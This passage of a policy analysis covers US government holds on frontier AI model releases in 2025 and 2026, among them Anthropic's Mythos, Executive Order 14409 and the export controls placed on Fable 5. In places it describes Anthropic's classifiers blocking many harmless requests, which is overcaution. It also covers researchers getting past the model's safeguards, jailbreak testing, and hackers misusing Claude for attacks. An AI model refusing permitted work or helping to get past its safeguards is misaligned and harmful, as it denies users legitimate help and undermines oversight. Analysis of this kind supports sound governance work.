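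The order didn't stop Hochul from signing, and she wrote on X that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI". The order may still have made a law close to California's more attractive, since the Justice Department would find it harder to single out New York. But her stated objections were to the bill's vagueness, and California had passed a law without a release bar before Trump signed the order. The order's effect on any future bar is clearer. A state that passed one would risk a federal lawsuit, which would give a governor who already had doubts another reason to refuse.

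### Weighing the explanations

The lack of legal authority explains the least. It explains why Trump could not have required approval of every model by decree, but Congress and the state legislatures didn't have that problem. If the law had been the main obstacle, legislators would have enacted bars on release and judges would have struck them down. Instead, governors acted before any court could rule.

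The race framing is a better explanation, mainly for Washington. In 2025 a federal mandate needed either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress, and he had already revoked a much lighter requirement to report test results. His administration did not back a compulsory hold that year. If it had done so while still talking about the race, that would have been strong evidence against this explanation.

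Competition with China is a less convincing explanation for what happened in the states. SB 1047 failed while Biden was president, four months before Trump made AI dominance official policy. New York's negotiators also removed the parts of the RAISE Act most likely to reach Chinese developers, which anyone mainly worried about helping China would have fought to keep. They replaced a test based on computing costs with one based on revenue. Route Fifty notes that the original test would have covered companies in countries such as China, which tend to have lower revenue than American ones. The negotiators also dropped a clause on models distilled from frontier models.

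A broader fear of losing the lead in AI did exist before Trump returned to office. Newsom began his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and Pelosi worried about the American AI industry as a whole. That fear does not depend on rivalry with China, because a governor can also lose companies to another state, such as Texas.

Industry lobbying fits the state record better. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) describes staunch resistance to SB 1047 from Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. Developers then won significant changes to SB 53, and Hochul used the resulting text as her opening offer on the RAISE Act. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Gounardes, the act's sponsor, claimed it had passed despite "millions in lobbying" but gave no breakdown. Campaign money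 was growing too. In August 2025, backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political group called Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. In November it made Bores, who was running for Congress, its first target. There is no public evidence that this changed Hochul's mind.

The best evidence against the lobbying explanation is the failure of the moratorium, which some of the richest companies in the world wanted. But they needed Congress to pass it, whereas blocking a release bar took only one governor's refusal. The industry was also divided, since Musk supported SB 1047 and Anthropic supported SB 53. A stronger test would be a release bar that failed even though the major developers accepted it, or one that survived their united opposition. Neither had happened by the end of 2025.

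Most Americans supported AI safety rules, so public opinion was not the obstacle to a hold. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred speed. Most also wanted independent experts to test AI systems. This is weaker evidence of support for a hold, because the question about rules included data security, which almost everybody favours, and didn't ask whether people would wait three months for a product they wanted. Politicians also have little reason to resist a determined industry over a policy that voters support but that rarely decides their vote.

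The remaining explanation is that no model had yet frightened enough people. Newsom, a leading opponent of barring releases, asked for evidence about capabilities, and Hawley and Blumenthal, whose bill was the strictest in Congress, proposed collecting it. Both sides agreed that the evidence was thin. No company withheld a frontier model in 2025 because of its hacking ability. The closest thing to a warning came in November, when Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing most of the work. Congress did not pass a mandate in response, which is weak evidence against this explanation. But the attack succeeded in only a few cases, it used a model that was already on sale, and only a few weeks of the year remained.

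Testing whether a lack of danger explained why there was no mandate required a model that its own developer considered too dangerous for general release. If Congress and the states still declined to legislate, that explanation would no longer hold. Anthropic provided such a case in April 2026.

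## Claude Mythos and the executive order of June 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public because of its hacking ability. Officials then discussed government approval of new models, and Trump cancelled the signing of a draft executive order because he thought it might make the United States lose its lead over China. On 2 June he signed a later version, Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government test models like Mythos before outside organisations get them. No federal rule had required Anthropic to withhold Mythos, and the order does not require developers to delay releases.

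### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. The maintainers of both had fixed these flaws before the announcement.

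In a separate post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, the company's security researchers (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) write that they gave the model a program on an isolated machine, asked it in a short paragraph to find a flaw, and usually gave it no further help. Human contractors checked 198 of the model's reports and gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating in 89 per cent of them.

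The bigger change was the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks. The researchers tested this on flaws in the Firefox browser that its developers had already fixed. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, had produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and had one by morning.

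Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding and reasoning, which every developer is pursuing. If they are right, other companies will build models with similar hacking abilities whether or not they mean to.

Outsiders could check little of this in April, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws and Anthropic withheld the details of the rest. For some of these it published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that will let others confirm later that the company held a given document at the time. Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026) cites research by AISLE, a security company, which found that open-source models could detect many of the same headline flaws. The article also reports that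 the UK's AI Security Institute ranked Mythos first on cybersecurity tasks but did not find it far ahead on every test. AISLE's result weakens the claim about finding flaws but has less bearing on the Firefox result, which concerned building attacks.

David Sacks, by then no longer Trump's lead AI official, was among those who suggested a commercial motive. He speculated that Anthropic limited access partly because it had less computing power than its competitors. Anthropic could have had both reasons, and outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered.

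### Project Glasswing, a hold the company chose

Anthropic named its limited release Project Glasswing. The company gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

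Anthropic set no end date for the limited release. Before it offered models of this class widely, it wanted safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous answers, and it planned to try these first on a less capable model. Carlini and colleagues write that the limited release was also meant to let defenders begin securing the most important systems before similar models became common. But Anthropic did not make progress on that work a condition for ending the limited release. If the safeguards had worked within a month, it could have ended the limited release while most of the flaws were still unfixed.

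Flaws were being found much faster than they were fixed. On 2 June, Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that verifying, disclosing and patching them had become the bottleneck. Its disclosure policy allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw to a maintainer and publishing the details. The company also expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards.

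Despite the hold, a small group in a private online forum got into Mythos on the day of the announcement, according to *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026).

Late in April Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of about 120. Administration officials told the company they opposed this on security grounds. Some also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's own work, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, which carried a Wall Street Journal report. The AI Action Plan had left release decisions to developers nine months earlier, but the White House was now asking one to share a model with fewer organisations than it had proposed.

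Anthropic added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries to the project on 2 June, after what it described as weeks of collaboration with the government and others. It is unknown whether the White House's objection caused the five-week gap. If it did, the objection amounted to an ad hoc hold, six weeks before the Commerce Department's letter to the same company. The hold would also have been a poor way to reach cyber readiness, because it would have kept the model from power, water and healthcare organisations that needed it for defence and were largely missing from the first group.

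### The quarrel with the Pentagon and the meeting of 17 April

The administration and Anthropic were already fighting when Mythos appeared. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the company to drop its limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, or lose a $200 million contract. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act. After Anthropic refused, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a step it had previously taken only against foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged this in court. One federal judge described the label as "Orwellian", but an appeals court declined in April to lift it entirely.

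The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and protects classified networks, used Mythos anyway to look for weaknesses in government software. On 17 April White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Both sides called the meeting "productive", and the White House said they had discussed "shared approaches and protocols" for the technology. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, Mythos led the administration to speed up its work on AI security policy, with Wiles in charge.

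Agencies still lacked clear instructions after relations improved. On 5 June Trump issued a national security memorandum that told defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Five days later, technology officials at federal agencies were still complaining that the White House had not told them how to get Mythos or use it on their networks, according to *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

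### The idea of an "FDA for AI"

On 4 May the New York Times reported that the administration was considering an executive order on the review of new models. A working group of executives and officials would develop the options. White House staff had described the plans to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the week before. An official, however, dismissed talk of an order as speculation.

People in Washington compared the vetting of AI models to the work of the Food and Drug Administration loosely that month. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), reported that some in the administration wanted preclearance similar to drug approval, in which independent testers would verify a model's safety before consumers got it. The New York Times described a weaker option, in which the NSA, the national cyber director's office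 and the director of national intelligence would oversee reviews. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, pointed out that these reviews would not necessarily block a release. Some officials wanted the government to see models first but let companies sell them on schedule.

Some of the pressure for the stricter version came from Trump's own supporters. Steve Bannon, his former adviser, and Amy Kremer, a right-wing organiser, wanted compulsory government security tests. On 15 May their faction sent the White House a letter asking for government approval of "potentially dangerous" systems before release. Kremer called advocating new regulation "antithetical" to her politics but said AI required a different approach. Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen were on the other side, according to *Trump to sign order on AI oversight as security fears mount*, a Reuters report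 by Freifeld, Rozen and Renshaw (2026). The letter is evidence that the race framing had not settled the matter on the American right.

The Commerce Department meanwhile expanded its testing. In May it announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to submit models to CAISI, as OpenAI and Anthropic already had. The details then disappeared from the department's website, and neither the department nor the White House told Reuters why. Technology industry advocates wanted CAISI to lead the government's response because companies were willing to work with its scientists voluntarily. The New York Times reported that the administration had sidelined the centre, and in the June order Trump gave the main decision to the NSA.

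### The May draft and the cancelled signing

Wiles, her deputy Walker Barrett, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross worked on the order for about a month, with input from AI companies. By 21 May, Reuters' sources described a voluntary framework. It would ask developers to give the government their models 90 days before public release and to let critical infrastructure providers, such as banks, use them early.

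Some industry officials had pushed for a shorter period of 14 days, according to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm that compared the May draft with the final order. Inside the administration, Bessent led the push for safeguards because he was worried about attacks on financial institutions, according to Gulf News' *Trump postpones AI order signing, 'I didn't like what I was seeing'*. Sacks, who had stepped down in March but still co-chaired the president's technology advisory committee, opposed the plan.

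The White House had invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on the afternoon of 21 May. A few hours beforehand, Trump told reporters he had postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of the order. CBS News' *Trump says he's postponing AI executive order* quotes him as saying "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and reports that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. He said the order "could have been a blocker" but did not name the provisions he objected to.

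Anonymous sources told The Washington Post that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had told Trump the system could slow AI development. The delay surprised White House officials, partly because Sacks had earlier said he could live with the order, according to Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order*.

The president withdrew a voluntary order hours before signing it, citing competition with China. This is the clearest case in the record of the argument about racing China stopping a measure on model releases, but twelve days later he privately signed a text that Dean Ball, the main drafter of the AI Action Plan, called "almost exactly similar." The main change cut the window from 90 days to 30. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that Sacks then dropped his opposition. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance,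 thought Sacks had won on timing but lost overall. The worry about China therefore shortened the window but did little to stop the government from asking for one.

### Whether any draft was compulsory

Press accounts disagree about how strict the earlier drafts were. Engadget reported that the order would originally have required companies to share advanced models with the government before launch, and that officials later made this voluntary. Tom's Hardware's June article *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* also mentions an early unsigned draft that would have been mandatory. Business Standard refers only to "earlier deliberations" about mandating government approval, which may not have reached a draft.

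There is much better evidence about the version Trump refused to sign on 21 May, which was not compulsory. Reuters and CBS News each had a source who described it as voluntary. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a group often aligned with the technology industry, compared the leaked text with the signed order and found that both rejected mandatory licensing.

It is unclear whether a compulsory version existed before that, because no such text is public. Even the version Engadget described would have required companies only to share their models, not to get permission to release them, which is closer to Biden's reporting requirement than to drug approval. Officials probably did discuss requiring approval before release, since Lyons and Business Standard both reported it, but nobody has shown that the idea got as far as a written order.

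### The hardening tasks in section 2

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has five sections. In the first, which states the order's purpose, Trump attributes American leadership to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He adds that advanced AI creates new national security concerns, and commits the government to hardening its own systems and private ones against attack.

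Section 2 gives the agencies their deadlines. "Secretary of War" is the administration's secondary title for the defence secretary.

| Due | Responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July | Committee on National Security Systems | Prioritise the defence of national security systems |
| 2 July | Secretary of War | Prioritise the defence of military information systems |
| 2 July | CISA, through the homeland security secretary | Issue binding directives for civilian agencies, expand AI-enabled defensive tools, and ease access to such tools for states and infrastructure operators |
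| 2 July | Treasury, with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director | Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities |
| 2 July | Office of Management and Budget | Find out whether existing grants can support AI tools that detect vulnerabilities |
| 1 August | Office of Personnel Management | Expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists |

The clearinghouse most directly addresses the problem Anthropic had described. Treasury would run it with AI companies and infrastructure operators, who would take part voluntarily. It would coordinate the search for flaws so that organisations did not duplicate or obstruct one another's scans, confirm that reported flaws were real, and decide which patches to develop and distribute first. The AI Action Plan had proposed a sharing centre at the Department of Homeland Security, but in February the centre still existed only as a memo. The choice of Treasury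 reflects Bessent's role in the debate and the importance given to banks.

Funding was a weakness from the start because Trump told agencies to carry out the order with existing funds. The Congressional Research Service notes that Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget. Mondaq (2026) also raises a legal problem, which is that some of the protection from lawsuits for companies that share threat information depends on a 2015 law that has repeatedly lapsed and that Congress has renewed only temporarily.

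CISA's task includes helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". But a hospital with access to a model still needs staff to act on what the model finds.

### The benchmark and the 30-day window in section 3

Section 3 gave Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified process for measuring how good a model is at hacking, and to set the level at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the science adviser and the head of CISA. Commerce has only a consulting role. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

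Trump's threshold depends on what a model can do, which is a better guide to danger than Biden's computing threshold, but unlike Biden's it is not public. Ball objected that most laboratory staff have no security clearance and so would not know whether the model they were training was covered. He also suspected that officials would fail to agree on anything better than the old computing threshold, and that secrecy would hide the failure.

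By the same date, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get the model early.

The 30 days in the order come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", a phrase that implies the government is the first of those partners. Public release comes later, on a date the order leaves entirely to the developer. Many reports, including Business Standard's, described the 30 days as coming before public release.

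The order gives the government up to 30 days with a covered model before trusted partners get it. It sets no minimum for the partners' early access, when most of the repair work would happen, so it doesn't determine how long the public waits. Suppose that a company finishes a model on 1 September, the NSA takes ten days to decide that it is covered, and the government uses the full 30 days. Trusted partners could have the model on 11 October, and the company could release it to the public the next day or wait until spring to let the partners fix their software. The clause also doesn't cover a developer that releases a model to the public without going through trusted partners.

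Mythos had already been through a longer process. By 2 June, partners had had access to it for at least eight weeks, with no public release in sight. Thirty days is also less than a quarter of the 135 days that Anthropic allows between reporting a flaw and publishing its details.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 may be "construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models. At the end of 2025, one plausible reason the US had no federal mandate was that no model had frightened enough people. Mythos did frighten people, including the officials who wrote this order, and Trump still ruled out a mandate. Industry pressure and the framing of AI as a race are therefore better explanations for the missing mandate, although the fear did produce the voluntary window.

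In section 4, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who break into computers with AI, under existing criminal laws. Under routine provisions in section 5, the order leaves agencies' statutory authority intact and creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A developer therefore could not sue under the order if the government kept its model for longer than 30 days or gave a rival a place among the trusted partners.

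### No hardening step is a condition of release

The deadlines for the hardening tasks in section 2 count from 2 June. The release window in section 3 counts back from the day a developer plans to give a particular model to its partners. No clause connects the two, so a company can release a covered model on the day it chooses even if CISA has issued no directive, Treasury has formed no clearinghouse and no hospital has installed a patch.

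The tasks would be hard to use as conditions of release anyway. Agencies must "prioritize" defence, form a body or issue guidance, and could do all of this on time while most of the vulnerable software stayed unrepaired. A condition would need a measurable target, such as a share of critical flaws that operators had fixed, and someone with authority to decide whether they had met it.

The closest connection is the clause on trusted partners, which aims to give early access to organisations that can strengthen critical infrastructure. A developer could delay release until they had done so, but the delay would still be the company's choice, as Glasswing was.

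### The case that the order went too far

Lyons's AEI article, written in May before the order, argues against compulsory vetting. He says a drug has fixed chemical properties, so its risks are bounded and testers can measure them, whereas a language model behaves differently across a nearly infinite range of uses. He argues that a government certificate would therefore give a false sense of security, and that the expense would burden start-ups more than large companies, which can absorb it. He also notes that Anthropic held Mythos back without being ordered to.

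The first argument is somewhat weaker against the June order, because the NSA's benchmark is meant to measure one kind of ability, not to certify that a model is safe. A low score could still wrongly reassure people, since testers can show that a model breaks into a test network but can't show that it never will. Lyons is right that Anthropic acted first with Glasswing, but the next developer may not be as careful, and Anthropic itself expected rivals to have such models within a year. Hatheway argues that a safety system which depends on who runs the company "is not a safety regime". The White House had also objected to the expansion of access more than a week before Lyons wrote, so the project was no longer purely private.

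Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that the clause on trusted partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes that fear reasonable. The order gives no criteria for choosing partners, as Mondaq notes, and early access to the best model is commercially valuable. An official could use the choice of partners to reward a bank or punish a laboratory, and the public would probably never find out.

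Chilson accepted that the order properly rejects licensing and thought the shorter window gave companies more certainty. But he objected that the NSA has no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, and the government has none for its advice on partners, so the real delay could exceed 30 days.

Other critics doubted that the window was voluntary. The blogger thezvi, in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, called it a de facto licensing requirement, because a laboratory that refused would risk the government's displeasure. The same post cites Jessica Tillipman's narrower point that companies that want federal business will have to take part. Ball thought the order laid the groundwork for licensing, and asked what the intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer, which the order does not explain. Thirty days of testing could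 show the NSA what to defend against, but only the developer can change the model.

Companies did not complain about the order in public. Anthropic and Microsoft both called it an important step. Either could have had reasons to say so regardless of its actual view, especially Anthropic, which was still in court with the Pentagon.

### The case that it did too little

The opposite complaint starts with section 3(c), which NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) says "slams the door" on an FDA for AI. The paper argues that the rest of the section nonetheless creates what a workable mandate would need, a government test that shows when a model has become dangerous, and that this is a sturdier foundation than Biden's order. This benchmark is the part of the order most likely to last, because a later president or Congress could attach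 a duty to it. But the threshold is classified, and a published law would have trouble relying on one that developers cannot read, so the government would first have to declassify at least part of it.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubted that the agencies could do the work. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. It had not had a Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office, and the White House wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million. This objection is stronger than the one about licensing, because even a compulsory window would achieve little if CISA, which warns hospitals and utilities, could not keep up with the warnings.

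The Congressional Research Service also notes that major developers might decline to take part, that the agencies might define covered models too narrowly, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The first problem looked minor in June, because five leading developers already had testing agreements with CAISI. But a foreign company that publishes its model weights has no reason to join, and the order has no power over it.

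The Brennan Center also asked what would happen if the 30 days ran out while testers and the developer still disagreed. Formally, the developer could go ahead, but it would know that the government had other ways to retaliate, and it could not know which of them officials would use. The agencies might have settled this in the finished framework, but the administration had not published it by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covered. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department acted without waiting for a framework and used its export powers, which section 5 had left intact, to make Anthropic suspend access to two newer models.

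## The government-imposed holds of June and July 2026

In April Anthropic said it would offer models like Mythos widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous answers. By June it thought it had them, and on 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Three days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls, and Anthropic switched both models off. On 26 June OpenAI restricted the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group because the administration had asked it to, though no published rule required either company to wait.

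### What Anthropic released on 9 June

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The company claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws more effectively than any other model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards because Anthropic had picked its users, who were to use it for defence. Fable 5 was for everyone else.

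Much of the difference comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and stop the main model from answering a dangerous request. Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that getting slightly past them would not be enough to obtain anything useful to an attacker. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and many users complained. In the month before launch, the company had also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

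Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that American officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. None of them found a "universal jailbreak", which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once, though Anthropic had warned at launch that somebody eventually would. The statement mentions no objection from the officials at that stage.

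Two days before the directive, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" for dangers that included cyberattacks, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block a model that failed the testing, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

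### The directive of 12 June

By 12 June, Amazon researchers had found and reported a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had learned of the report. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so officials had reason to take the report seriously.

The two sides disagree about what came next. An official told Axios that the administration "tried to get Anthropic to pause releasing the latest models" and failed, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. David Sacks said Anthropic refused a request from officials to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. Both accounts could be accurate, since Anthropic might well have refused if it thought the evidence was insufficient.

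Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Amodei that, "until further notice", the company needed an "individually-validated license" to send Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any destination worldwide, or to any foreign person wherever located. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

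Ten days earlier, Trump had made the NSA, not Commerce, responsible for deciding which models had dangerous hacking abilities. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that Lutnick's letter had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it, S&P Global (2026) reported. Tech Policy Press describes a "frenzied process" inside the administration in the days before, so other officials were probably involved informally. Nobody outside the administration can tell whether anyone asked the NSA about Fable 5, or whether the agency agreed that the model was dangerous.

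### Why Americans lost access too

The directive formally applied only to foreign persons, whom the export regulations define as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. That included a customer in Paris, an Indian student in Ohio and some of Anthropic's own engineers. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening and left its other models running. In a newsletter, the Council on Foreign Relations called the order "tantamount to a blanket ban".

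With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic could perhaps have asked business customers to certify which of their staff were Americans and kept Mythos 5 running for partners that were able to do so. Checking the nationality of everybody who uses a consumer chatbot would have taken much longer. The lack of notice is therefore probably a better explanation for why Mythos 5 went offline for American defenders than for why Fable 5 did.

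Rozenshtein warned that the bar on foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers the company needed to repair the safeguards. Lutnick restored their access to Mythos 5 two weeks later.

### The provisions Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach a military-intelligence user in a country of concern, such as China or Russia.

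Legal critics mostly doubted that letting someone question a model over the internet counts as an export. Mayer Brown adds that the bureau had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remained on its website. The firm also notes that the regulations define technology by the items it is needed to develop, produce or use, and that Lutnick named no controlled item for which the models were needed.

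Mayer Brown accepts that the government's worry about foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, given what the public knew about the models' hacking ability. But the firm found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds.

On 14 June security researchers published an open letter asking the government to reconsider. AI Village, which helped to draft the letter, accepts in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) that states may regulate technology companies but argues that this approach did "far more harm than good" to cyber defence. On 18 June members of the House of Representatives questioned the new use of export law in a letter to Lutnick, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

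On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the directive. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority and, as Harvard Law Review notes, that a model's answers may be the kind of informational materials that Congress has protected from sanctions. The controls ended a week later, so the court had little time to consider either argument.

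### How the controls ended

Anthropic's staff met officials online over the following days, and its technical staff went to the Commerce Department on 15 June. Lutnick wrote again on 26 June and, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), said the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that the department had assessed the risk of diversion, meaning that the models might reach the wrong users. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations on a list attached to the letter, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed offline.

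The list consisted of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. So the version with fewer safeguards became available again first. This makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the model, because a short list of known users is easier to trust than a classifier that anyone in the world can attack.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. In a letter quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, he said the company had agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models. The reference to future releases could mean anything from advance notice to a veto, and neither side has published the terms.

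Anthropic's list of commitments is more specific. For models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, the company promised the government earlier access to the model and its safeguards, and said its engineers would work beside the official testers. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, give government researchers computing power, and join the vulnerability clearinghouse that Trump had ordered Treasury to set up. None of these commitments sets a waiting period.

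The company had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It admits that the new classifier interrupts harmless coding work more often than the old one. Researchers from CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards that had led another part of their department to act.

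### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. Of the three models in the series, Sol is the strongest, Terra is meant for everyday work and Luna is the cheapest. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said Sol's largest gains were in cybersecurity, particularly in finding and exploiting flaws.

Before the launch, OpenAI showed the government its plans and what the models could do. It wrote that, "at their request", it was starting with a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) puts the number of partners at about 20. OpenAI's wording suggests that it merely passed on the names, but *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) describes the partners as approved by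 the administration. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also seems to have thought the government had a say in the choice, since he wrote that he didn't object to extensive safety testing but didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

OpenAI said it went along because the preview was a short-term step and "the strongest path to broader availability" within weeks. It also complained that such a process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders.

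CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions on the spot, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. On 7 July Axios reported that the Commerce Department had approved a broad launch. Reuters could not immediately verify this (*OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*), but Stan also reported the clearance on 8 July. The public launch began on 9 July (Quartz, 2026), after a 13-day preview.

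OpenAI's wait came after its partners had the models, and Trump's June order sets no length for that stage. Engadget compares the wait with the order's 30-day review, which covers a different stage. The framework for such reviews was also not due until August. The administration was improvising, and OpenAI described the preview as a stopgap while the two sides worked out a "repeatable process".

The request also covered more than the dangerous model. Engadget reports that Terra is meant to perform about as well as GPT-5.5, which had been on sale since April. Concern about hacking is a weak reason to hold back a cheaper version of a model the public could already buy. OpenAI may have wanted to launch all three models together, or officials may have wanted to test them all before clearing any.

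### The cases side by side

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position when the hold began | On public sale for three days | In use by chosen partners | Finished but unreleased |
| Length | Controls for 18 days, access back on the 19th | Offline for 14 days, then limited to approved organisations | 13 days |
| Users during the hold | None | None, then a government list | About 20 partners |
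| Legal basis | Export control | Export control | None; a request |
| Reason given | None in the directive | None in the directive | Government testing |
| Who decided | The Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Secretary | The administration asked and OpenAI agreed |
| What came before its end | A new classifier and company commitments | Talks and company commitments | Further CAISI tests and meetings |

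These holds were all ad hoc and short. They differed greatly in law, because Anthropic faced prosecution if it refused and OpenAI faced no formal penalty. The difference was smaller in practice. OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after Commerce had shown what it could do to a model already on sale, so officials didn't need to mention an export letter for OpenAI to think of one. Ghaffary and Eastland write that the company acted "under pressure".

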